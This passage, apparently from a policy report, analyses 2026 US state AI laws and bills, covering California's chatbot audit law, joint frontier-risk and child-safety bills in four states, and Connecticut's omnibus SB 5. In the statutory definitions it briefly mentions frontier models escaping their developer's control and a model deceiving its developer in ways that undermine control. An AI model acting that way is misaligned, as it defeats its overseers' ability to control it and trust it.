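Common Sense Media and OpenAI then each proposed a ballot initiative on children's chatbots. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* points out that this surprised observers, because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 a few months earlier. OpenAI was now supporting the return of an audit requirement that would apply to its own products. The new measure would have required independent audits of chatbots for risks to minors and reports to the state's attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

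Several child-safety and technology groups still opposed the measure. One critic told LAist that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change it later, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. The privacy group EPIC (2026) thought its protections were too narrow and objected to limits on families' ability to sue. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead. Encode, a frontier-safety group that had sponsored SB 53, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with the children's group Fairplay (2026): "We cannot have industry writing its own rules when it comes to protecting kids." Although Encode agreed with the measure's independent audit, it helped to stop the measure because it distrusted the process and the company behind it.

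The measure never reached voters, but legislators reused its framework. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The final votes were 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly (Senator Padilla's office, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

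The law requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. It is the only US law to do so, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). Legislators weakened the audit requirement during the summer. The table compares the July draft, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

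| Feature of the audit | Draft of July 2026 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 days after the attorney general adopts regulations, which were due by 2028 | By 1 January 2029 for existing chatbots; before launch for later ones |
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before a major change that increases the risk to children |
| What the attorney general receives | The full report | A summary, with the full report only on request and for cause |
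| Access for researchers | Anonymised audit data | None |

Operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators also removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no equivalent duty for frontier models, so companies have now avoided a broad "unreasonable risk" rule on both child safety and frontier models.

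The remaining requirements are still stronger than anything in SB 53. From 2029, a large company must have an independent audit done before launching a companion chatbot for California's children. A critical report would not automatically stop the launch, because the law sets no pass mark, but the attorney general could ask a court for an order against a company that broke the rules. The audit requirement returned less than a year after Newsom vetoed AB 1064. SB 243 left enough pressure for a much tougher law, so this episode does not fit Leicht's worry that a narrow fix uses up the pressure for a broader one, at least where children are concerned.

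In the same week, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for recognising independent organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The SB 813 system is voluntary, so California did not make audits compulsory for frontier developers, although Senator McNerney's office says it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. Connecticut and Virginia already had similar frameworks, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Illinois had gone further in July by requiring annual audits of major frontier developers.

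Supporters of linkage can take some encouragement from the Senate votes. Senators unanimously passed SB 1119, a child safety bill with a compulsory audit. An earlier text of SB 813, which proposed a framework for AI auditors more generally, drew seven votes against, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). But the bills asked for different things, and a compulsory audit of frontier models might have drawn far more opposition than either.

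### Could chatbot audits help control frontier risks?

California's new register of auditors is the best argument that child safety measures could help later frontier regulation. It will cover any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, not just audits about children. If California later required frontier audits, it would already have a list of registered firms, a way to report misconduct and rules on conflicts of interest. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the responsible agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Supporters of a new frontier law would not have to justify that expense from scratch.

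SB 1119 also addresses how to show outsiders sensitive material without leaking it, a problem any frontier audit would face. Auditors can see the documents they reasonably need, but the company can make them read those documents on its premises and forbid copying. OpenAI, Google and Meta build both popular chatbots and frontier models, so some of their staff might gain experience with auditors that would help in frontier audits. Some testing skills carry over too. An auditor who knows how a chatbot's safeguards weaken over a long conversation about self-harm has a better idea of how they might fail in a conversation about poisons.

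But most of what the SB 1119 auditor examines is unrelated to catastrophe. The audit covers whether the company has adopted and followed policies to protect children who use the product, on matters such as age checks, time limits, advertising and responses to suicidal users. An auditor would need biologists to check whether a model could help an adult make a pathogen, and security specialists to check whether it could help with cyberattacks. The register does not guarantee such expertise, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its requirements.

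The products covered also differ. SB 1119 applies to companies that offer companion chatbots to the public, excludes chatbots that only a company's staff use at work, and lifts most duties from operators that keep children out. It doesn't cover an unreleased model running inside a laboratory, even though that might be the company's most dangerous model. If a small firm builds its chatbot on another company's model, the audit duty falls on the small firm, not the model's developer. A company may reuse an audit it commissioned under another statute only if the two audits have substantially similar scope, which a serious frontier audit and a child-safety audit would not.

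The auditing institutions would transfer more easily, but they may be weaker than frontier advocates would like. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final version, which only stops them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes for a job at an AI company next year therefore has a reason to be lenient. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed even this version, along with SB 813, because it did not want a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

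Concern about child safety also only partly explains these institutions. Bauer-Kahan's proposal to register auditors dates from 2025 and was never limited to children's products. SB 813 drew on the expert report, and when Newsom signed both bills he cited "concerns raised in recent incidents" and the need for safeguards to protect the public. California might have built much the same system without any chatbot bills. Adam's Law adds guaranteed work for auditors, since large operators will have to hire them. The first of those audits is due by January 2029, the deadline for opening the register, so frontier regulators who need experienced auditors before then will have to find them elsewhere.

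## Four state bills of 2026 that joined catastrophic risk to child protection

In early 2026, legislators in four states proposed bills that joined frontier AI rules to child protection, which nobody in California had tried in 2025. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* described bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that built on the California and New York frontier laws and added protections for children. Republicans dominate the legislatures of Tennessee, Utah and Nebraska (which is officially nonpartisan), so the bills there tested whether child safety could win support for frontier rules outside the Democratic states that had passed them first. None of the four bills became law, but that summer Illinois enacted a separate frontier law that required the annual outside audits California had dropped and included no child safety duties.

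### One structure for two kinds of risk

Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was the most ambitious of the four bills. It would have required large companies to write, publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan" for managing "covered risks", meaning catastrophic risks and child safety risks.

In defining catastrophic risk, the drafters kept the usual thresholds for casualties and damage from a single incident. The incident had to involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The drafters defined a child safety risk as the risk that a chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally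 or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. This definition relied on a comparison with human conduct, so they did not have to list forbidden topics.

Each set of duties had its own threshold. A large frontier developer was a company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue of at least $500 million, counting its affiliates. A large chatbot provider was a company with at least $25 million in revenue whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors. A company could be both, as OpenAI would have been.

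The joint plan put two largely separate plans in one document. Frontier developers had to explain how they tested for dangerous capabilities, protected unreleased model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does), and managed the risks of using their models internally. Chatbot providers had to explain how they assessed and reduced harm to minors. The two groups shared only some general duties, such as following recognised standards, updating the plan and responding to incidents, so a legislator could delete either half of the bill without disabling the other. The annual audit applied only to frontier developers, so it was not the shared audit that Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media had in mind.

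The definition of child safety risk covered only chatbots that a frontier developer operated using its own model. Read literally, the bill would have required a smaller company that built a companion chatbot on someone else's model to write a plan for a risk that, under that definition, its product could not pose.

The other three bills followed the same pattern but imposed fewer duties. The table draws on the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), Legilist's *HB 1898* (2026), which summarises the Tennessee bill as it stood before its sponsors cut it down, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

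| Feature | Illinois SB 3261 | Utah HB 286 | Tennessee HB 1898 | Nebraska LB 1083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | One joint plan | Two separate plans | Two separate plans | One joint plan |
| Who had child-safety duties | Large chatbot providers | Large frontier developers with a chatbot | Large chatbot providers | Large chatbot providers |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger | Same | Same | Same |
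| Annual third-party audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine for a frontier developer | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

Sponsors in the three Republican states left out the two most restrictive core provisions from the start. Even if all three bills had passed intact, they would have added nothing stronger than the framework, reporting and whistleblower duties California already had. Their failure is therefore little evidence of whether child safety could help pass an audit requirement in those states.

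### Who promoted the design

The Secure AI Project, a San Francisco non-profit that had co-sponsored California's SB 53, promoted bills in several states that combined catastrophic risk with child protection. TechBuzz News (2026) reported that it "helped shape the legislation" in Utah. The sponsor's announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, credited AI experts and child-safety groups with extensive input and quoted Encode, another group working on frontier AI. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, testified for the Nebraska bill and briefed a state advisory council in Tennessee. The Illinois and Tennessee bills had the same title and long, nearly identical passages, which suggests a common template.

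Doris told Nebraska's senators that most legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI. He said the state should therefore let developers write their own safety standards but make them publish those standards, "so we can hold them to their own promises".

Supporters relied on child safety both to win votes and to keep the White House from objecting. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety. At the February hearing in Nebraska, the bill's sponsor argued that it complied with the order because the order let states regulate AI where minors were concerned, according to the Legislature's report, *AI safety regulations considered*. Doris made a similar argument in Tennessee.

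The Secure AI Project and Encode commissioned a January survey in which more than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of the Utah bill, according to Deseret News (2026). One question was about protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children", so the answers cannot show how many people wanted protocols for critical risks without the child protection.

### Utah: a one-sentence memo

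Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, unveiled HB 286 the day before the legislature's 2026 session opened. At the committee hearing on 27 January, he told the story of Adam Raine, the California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans*). The committee approved the bill unanimously.

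Fiefia used the death to support more than a rule about children. He told the House that the company had rushed out its chatbot to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. If those failures caused the death, a law making developers follow their published safety plans would be a reasonable remedy. The same duty would apply to plans for preventing a biological attack, which connects child protection to catastrophic risk.

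In January, Senate majority leader Kirk Cullimore told Deseret News that senators would probably support Fiefia's separate chatbot bill because it dealt with consumer protection. He worried that HB 286 might influence how companies built future models and might conflict with the intent of Trump's order. He thought the bill needed work but did not consider it dead.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Cullimore a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its whole argument was one sentence declaring that the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that went against its AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* reported that White House officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times without offering any changes that would make the bill acceptable. A source told Axios that one official had said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

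The House majority leader then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and members never took a final vote. House Speaker Mike Schultz first sympathized with the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security. In March he told Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" (*Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law*, 2026). Fiefia's supporters had hoped that child safety would make the frontier duties acceptable, but Schultz used it as the standard for judging those duties excessive.

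Parents defended the whole bill. Jennie DeSerio, whose son died by suicide in 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about it, signed a letter with eight other bereaved or affected parents asking state leaders to reconsider. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the letter, from the group ParentsRISE!, described HB 286 as the "bare minimum". Supporters of linkage expect this kind of loyalty from partner groups, though Leicht doubts they will show it. But legislative leaders could point the parents to Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, which required hourly reminders to minors that a companion chatbot was not human and banned it from encouraging self-harm. Schultz promised that the House would "for sure" go ahead with that bill.

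KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that HB 438 passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate. The session ended on 6 March with neither bill enacted. Utah's frontier provisions therefore failed along with the bill that contained them, and no narrower law replaced them. Setting them aside was not enough to pass the children's bill.

### Tennessee: what the amendment cut

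Tennessee's sponsors, Senator Ken Yager and Deputy House Speaker Jason Zachary, presented HB 1898 and its Senate companion, SB 2171, as protection for children and families. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records three House committee votes in March, of 7–0, 20–0 and 11–0. The bill still contained its frontier duties then. Committee votes are easy to give, but these show that rules against catastrophic AI risk could advance in a Republican legislature without opposition.

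Yager told a Senate committee on 24 March that the bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children. Two weeks later, before a different committee, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that hearing, reports that he said the White House had suggested narrowing the bill, and gives the vote as 6–3. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that Doris later confirmed that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new text reflected its feedback.

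StateScoop described an earlier version of the bill that still covered frontier developers, but the final House amendment went much further. The table compares that version with the amendment as the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026) describes it.

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for managing catastrophic risk, including security for unreleased models | Required of large frontier developers | Cut |
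| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a frontier model | Required | Cut |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Cut |
| Summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Every three months | Cut |
| Ban on misleading statements | Covered catastrophic and child safety risks | Covers child safety risks only |
| Child safety plan, risk summaries and incident reports | Required of large chatbot providers | Kept |
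| Maximum fine | $3 million for a frontier developer's repeat violation; $50,000 for a chatbot provider | $50,000 |

No core safety provision survived the amendment, but its drafters could keep most of the child-safety text because the original bill had given child safety a separate plan, reports and fines. The House adopted the amendment 92–1 on 16 April and passed the bill 94–0.

The bill failed despite the concession. Senators had sent their version back to committee the day before, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists it as dead on 24 April. Tennessee passed one chatbot law that session, which bars chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, the state's commission on intergovernmental relations, reports that legislators turned two other chatbot bills into requests for studies. The mental health law is too different in subject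 from the joint bill to count as displacing it, so Tennessee's frontier provisions are best scored as lost with the bill, although the House had already removed them.

Industry groups had opposed both halves of the bill. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told senators that the frontier duties fell "well outside any child safety exception" in Trump's order. It also warned that the bill would burden a Nashville startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding, though such a company's revenue would have been far below the bill's thresholds. CCIA's *HB 1898* (2026) objected that the bill used an outdated concept of catastrophic risk that California and New York had abandoned. The texts give little support for this claim. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition that Illinois later adopted virtually identical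 to California's and New York's, and Tennessee's was very similar to it.

CCIA also objected to the child-safety rules, because it thought companies should protect minors through their finished products rather than through the design of the underlying models. Removing the frontier duties could therefore reduce industry opposition but not end it.

### Nebraska: a different bill under the same number

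Senator Tanya Storer introduced LB 1083 in January and later made it her priority bill for the session. At the February hearing she cited teenagers who had taken their lives with a chatbot's encouragement. The attorney general's office, the Secure AI Project, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference testified in favour, and nobody testified against. Its support was unusually broad for a bill that dealt with biological weapons and escaped AI models.

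The committee then voted 7–0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text with LB 939, Senator Dave Murman's bill on chatbots with human-like features. The Family Alliance and the Catholic Conference had also testified for LB 939, so they had little reason to fight for the original bill when senators dropped its frontier duties.

Murman's substitute would have required companies to put users' psychological well-being and privacy ahead of profit, used age checks to keep minors away from human-like chatbots, and let people sue for up to $10,000 per incident. These terms were strict, so the committee evidently did not choose the text to please industry. The committee gave no reason for the exchange in its published statement, though MultiState lists Nebraska among the states where frontier bills stalled or changed after federal pressure.

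Nebraska's legislature postponed LB 1083 indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). It passed another chatbot measure, LB 525, by 49 votes to none, and AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) lists Nebraska among the states that enacted chatbot safety laws that month. This is the clearest case of displacement among the four states, because legislators acted on the popular concern but enacted none of the core safety provisions.

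### Illinois: the sponsor who tried both

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the joint bill, SB 3261, on 3 February. Seven senators co-sponsored it, including the Republican Sue Rezin, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). The bill went to a subcommittee on AI and social media and never reached a floor vote.

Two other Illinois bills competed with it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) covered only frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

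Edly-Allen and Senator Laura Ellman, who had co-sponsored the joint bill, in effect split its subjects between them. On 13 May Edly-Allen announced SB 315, a frontier bill in a package of eight. Ellman took up chatbots in SB 316. Her bill would have required companies to tell users at least every three hours that they were talking to a machine, and to stop companions aimed at minors from producing sexually explicit material, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ellman advances AI companion safety bill to protect youth and vulnerable users*.

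The frontier half became law in Illinois as SB 315, but the chatbot half failed. The Senate passed SB 315 52–5 and the House passed it 110–0. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The table compares the law's main duties, as listed in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with those of the joint bill.

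| Core provision | Joint bill, SB 3261 | Frontier law, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included |
| Safety framework | Included | Included |
| Incident reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2027 | Every year from 2028 |
| Power to order corrections or block a release | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Not included |
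| Maximum fine for a frontier developer | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Edly-Allen gave up the release ban and a year of audits. The law also gained a shorter reporting deadline and larger fines for repeat violations, possibly in exchange. Her single-subject law was stronger in most respects than anything the three Republican states had considered.

The audit requirement survived serious opposition. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called it expensive and complained that it broke the common framework of the California and New York laws. The Senate's Republican leader said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators responded by specifying who could perform an audit, what it should cover and how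 auditors should protect company secrets.

Anthropic, which supported the bill along with OpenAI, requested some of those changes. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, kept the audit after legislators looked into whether enough firms could carry it out. He pointed to small specialist companies and the large accounting firms, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*. The RAND panel had put mandatory audits among the least promising measures 16 months earlier.

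Illinois legislators still acted on child safety in the same session, passing a law on children's social media feeds with no votes against it, according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children*. That law may have met some of the demand for action on child safety and made SB 316 less urgent.

### Joint and single-subject bills compared

| State | Joint bill | Child-safety or chatbot bill | Frontier-only bill |
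|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286: unanimous in committee, no final vote | HB 438: House 68–1, three votes short in the Senate | No comparable bill |
| Tennessee | HB 1898: frontier duties cut, House 94–0, died in the Senate | Ban on chatbots posing as mental health professionals: enacted | No comparable bill |
| Nebraska | LB 1083: committee replaced the text 7–0, then postponed indefinitely | LB 525: 49–0, enacted | No comparable bill |
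| Illinois | SB 3261: no floor vote | SB 316: failed | SB 315: Senate 52–5, House 110–0, enacted |

Illinois comes closest to a matched comparison, because Senator Edly-Allen put frontier rules with annual audits before the same legislature both with and without child protection measures. The joint bill, SB 3261, did worse, contrary to what supporters of linkage would expect. But it never lost a vote; Edly-Allen set it aside for a frontier-only bill that was part of a larger package and had the support of two leading developers. The joint bill might also have passed with those advantages. The earlier frontier-only bill, SB 3312, also stalled, so covering only one subject was not enough.

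In Illinois, splitting the subjects probably protected the frontier rules from whatever stopped SB 316. The chatbot provisions failed, and in a joint bill the audits might have failed with them. Advocates usually worry about the reverse, that frontier clauses will cause a popular children's bill to fail.

The other three states offer no such comparison, but a frontier-only bill would probably have struggled even more there, since child safety did much to win the unanimous committee votes and the support of family groups. Linkage led legislators to consider frontier rules they might otherwise have ignored. But it did little to protect those rules afterwards, because each legislature could act on children's safety without them, through a second bill from the same sponsor in Utah, an amendment in Tennessee and a rival text in Nebraska.

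### Other explanations for the results

Party control explains part of the pattern. The frontier law passed in Illinois, where Democrats held both chambers and the governorship, as they did in California and New York. But the Illinois House vote was unanimous, so Republicans there also supported annual audits of frontier developers. As the minority party, they couldn't have stopped SB 315 and risked little by voting for it, though their votes are still evidence against the idea that Republicans reject such rules on principle.

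White House pressure explains more. It came shortly before Utah's leaders abandoned HB 286, and Tennessee's sponsor reportedly cited it when he narrowed his bill. The evidence is not entirely clear, since Cullimore had objected to HB 286 before the memo and Utah's chatbot bill failed without a comparable memo against it. Still, a Republican leader who already had doubts had much less reason to negotiate once the administration had called the bill unfixable.

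The exception for child safety in Trump's order may even have hurt the joint bills. Supporters hoped it would cover everything in them, but federal officials and trade groups could use it to accept the child safety provisions and oppose the rest. Tennessee's sponsors cut the rest from their bill. In Utah the administration did not offer that compromise. Model Republic (2026), a newsletter critical of Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, noted that the White House had rejected all of HB 286, including its protections for children.

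Timing also favoured Illinois. Utah's session ended about three weeks after the memo, which left Fiefia little time to negotiate. Illinois legislators worked until the end of May and amended their audit clause repeatedly. By then frontier risk had become easier to explain without a story about a chatbot. Anthropic had announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too powerful to release publicly. The Secure AI Project's policy director testified that three leading companies had found their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Trump himself was considering an order on how developers should report powerful models to federal officials.

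Developers' support also mattered, and it may have depended on keeping catastrophic risk and child protection in separate bills. OpenAI backed SB 315 as a step towards a common national standard for the most capable models and the worst harms. A joint bill with its own child-safety plan would have differed more from the California and New York texts. The companies did accept one large difference, the annual audit, so they did not insist on complete uniformity.

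These influences all favoured Illinois in May over Utah in February, and four states are too few to separate their effects. A joint bill introduced in a Republican state after Mythos, with developers' support, would be a fairer test. Fiefia has said he will keep working with industry to revise his bill before Utah's next session.

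## Jobs: Connecticut's 2026 law and federal proposals on AI layoffs

In the spring of 2026, as the joint bills on catastrophic risk and child protection failed in other states, Connecticut passed Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), which dealt with both. The law also covered hiring software, layoffs, social media feeds and training for workers. Its frontier section contains only whistleblower protection, the least demanding of the core safety provisions. Members of Congress who worry about jobs have proposed much stronger measures, but Congress has passed none of them.

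### How SB 5 got past the governor

The first AI bill from Senator James Maroney, the Democrat who wrote SB 5, became law in 2023 and only required the state government to disclose its own use of AI, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* In 2024 he proposed a bill to stop private companies' automated systems from discriminating in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), from CBIA, the state's main business association, reports that the bill died after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, said he would veto it. Lamont wanted governors to act together. "You shouldn't have one state doing it," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2024).

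Maroney tried again in 2025. That bill would also have required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the businesses that deployed them, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). The documents were meant to help those businesses assess and monitor their systems, so the requirement had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Senate dropped many of the developer rules, including those on general-purpose AI (CBIA, *AI Regulatory Measure Fails*, 2025). These concessions helped win over Republican senators but not Lamont, and the House speaker again declined to call a vote. Maroney told Pluribus News that he regretted not building "a bigger coalition to get the important parts of the bill passed".

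| Bill | Senate | House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 2 (2024) | 24–12 | No vote | Died after a veto threat |
| SB 2 (2025) | 32–4 | No vote | Died after a veto threat |
| SB 5 (2026) | 32–4 | 131–17 | Signed |

The version of Maroney's bill that left committee in early April 2026 already covered frontier developers, chatbots, hiring tools and layoffs. On 21 April he replaced its entire text with an amendment that added parts of two bills requested by Governor Lamont. One was for a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test products under lighter rules, and the other limited children's use of social media and chatbots. Maroney also added a provision from the labour committee on hiring software. He told CT Mirror (2026) that the session was nearly over and many AI bills were still waiting, "so we're trying to combine where we can".

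A later CT Mirror article (2026) gives a more political explanation, which is that Lamont had become willing to tie the fate of his own legislation to Maroney's. In return, Maroney also agreed to a request from Lamont's office to remove a rule requiring employers to explain decisions against a worker or applicant when AI had played a part, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*.

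The bill needed the extra measures to win Governor Lamont's support, and once he was satisfied the House was willing to vote. It didn't need them to find votes in the Senate, since the margin there was the same as in 2025. This was a logroll between a senator and the governor, and the measures Lamont contributed concerned children and business more than jobs.

The frontier section was already in the bill when they made the deal. Few legislators can have studied the final wording. Senator Rob Sampson, a Republican, complained that he had "just got this bill" and that it was the third or fourth full replacement in about 24 hours. This fits Krutz's account of omnibus bills.

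Lamont signed the bill on 27 May, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), though Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives 11 May instead. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont announced the signing on 2 June in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026).

### What the frontier section requires

The section took effect on 1 October 2026. It applies to any company doing business in Connecticut that trains, or intends to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

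The law defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois's joint bill did, and specifies murder, assault, extortion and theft as the serious crimes that count.

A frontier developer may not have a rule, policy or contract that lets it punish any employee for using Connecticut's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to the authorities of illegal or suspected illegal conduct. But Connecticut doesn't require developers to follow a safety framework, so a company could test a dangerous model carelessly without breaking any state law on frontier AI.

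A second protection covers dangers that may be perfectly legal, but it is limited to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address certain risks. These are:

- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to injury or damage;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that undermines control and materially increases catastrophic risk.

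The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activity poses "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. A salesperson with the same evidence would have only the general protection.

As worded, both protections ban company rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation, not retaliation itself. A court might well treat a dismissal as proof of such a policy, but the company could argue that it isn't.

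Large developers must also set up an internal channel by 1 January 2027 for covered employees to report these dangers anonymously. The company must give the employee "reasonable updates" on its investigation and any action it takes. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and updates with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. All frontier developers, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights.

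The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about that much every minute, so the fine alone will not deter it. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and the company can't suspend that order by appealing. If the state wins, it can recover its legal costs.

Some published accounts describe tougher rules than the enacted law contains. PPC Land (2026) reports fines of up to $15,000 a day for chatbot operators and monthly updates for whistleblowers, but both provisions come from the committee version. The enacted law instead treats chatbot violations as unfair trade practices. The $1,000 limit for frontier developers is the same in both versions.

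### What the Senate took out

The committee version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) had a stronger frontier section.

| Feature | Committee version | Law |
|---|---|---|
| After an employee's report | The developer must investigate and immediately end any danger it confirms | No express duty to investigate or end the danger |
| Updates to the employee | Every month until the investigation ends | "Reasonable" |
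| A model that evades human control | Counts as a catastrophic risk if the harm is large enough | Not a separate kind of catastrophic risk |
| Detailed regulations | The consumer protection commissioner may write them | No such power |
| Enforcement | The commissioner can impose fines; the attorney general can sue at the commissioner's request | The attorney general can sue without a request |

The most important loss from the committee version was the duty to end a confirmed danger. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce that duty, which would have given Connecticut a limited form of the strongest core provision, the authority to order corrections. This would have applied only if an employee first made a report and the report proved right. Under the enacted law, a court can only make the company follow the rules on retaliation, reporting and notices.

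The Senate amendment weakened whistleblower protection and removed the limited power to order corrections. The legislature's research office, OLR (2026), lists the frontier section among those the amendment modified but gives no reason for the changes. Neither version required a safety framework or incident reports to the government. *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that Connecticut borrowed the definitions in California's and New York's frontier laws but left out most of the duties.

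The same amendment created a pilot scheme similar to an audit, which the consumer protection department will run from July 2027. The department can approve up to five independent organisations to check AI models against standards for preventing harm. Each organisation will propose which risks to assess, so one could choose biological weapons. Developers don't have to take part. Their main incentive is that they can use a successful check as evidence if someone sues them over an injury or property damage. They can't use it as a defence against the attorney general. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, before it ends in June 2030.

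The whistleblower section probably had enough support to pass alone. California's Senate had approved the first, narrow version of SB 53 without a vote against it the year before, and CCIA, one of SB 5's main critics in the technology industry, complained mostly about the bill's effect on customer service chats and productivity software. But the Connecticut House had refused for two years to vote on Maroney's rules for private companies, and a small frontier bill might never have reached the floor in a crowded session. Putting the section in the omnibus bill got it a vote but weakened it somewhat.

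The section did little to attract support for SB 5 in return. Lamont's announcement describes the rules on social media, chatbots, hiring and training but doesn't mention frontier models. Leicht expects legislators to trade away frontier clauses that few voters have heard of. Obscurity may have helped this mild clause survive, since hardly anyone had a reason to fight over it, but it also meant few people would notice when senators weakened it.

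### What workers got

The labour rules in SB 5 are fairly mild too. Since October 2026, employers that give the state the federally required notice of a mass layoff or plant closing must also disclose whether the layoffs are related to AI or another technological change. They do not have to delay the layoffs, retrain anyone or pay compensation. The University of Connecticut must study AI's effect on the state's workforce and recommend a strategy by January 2027.

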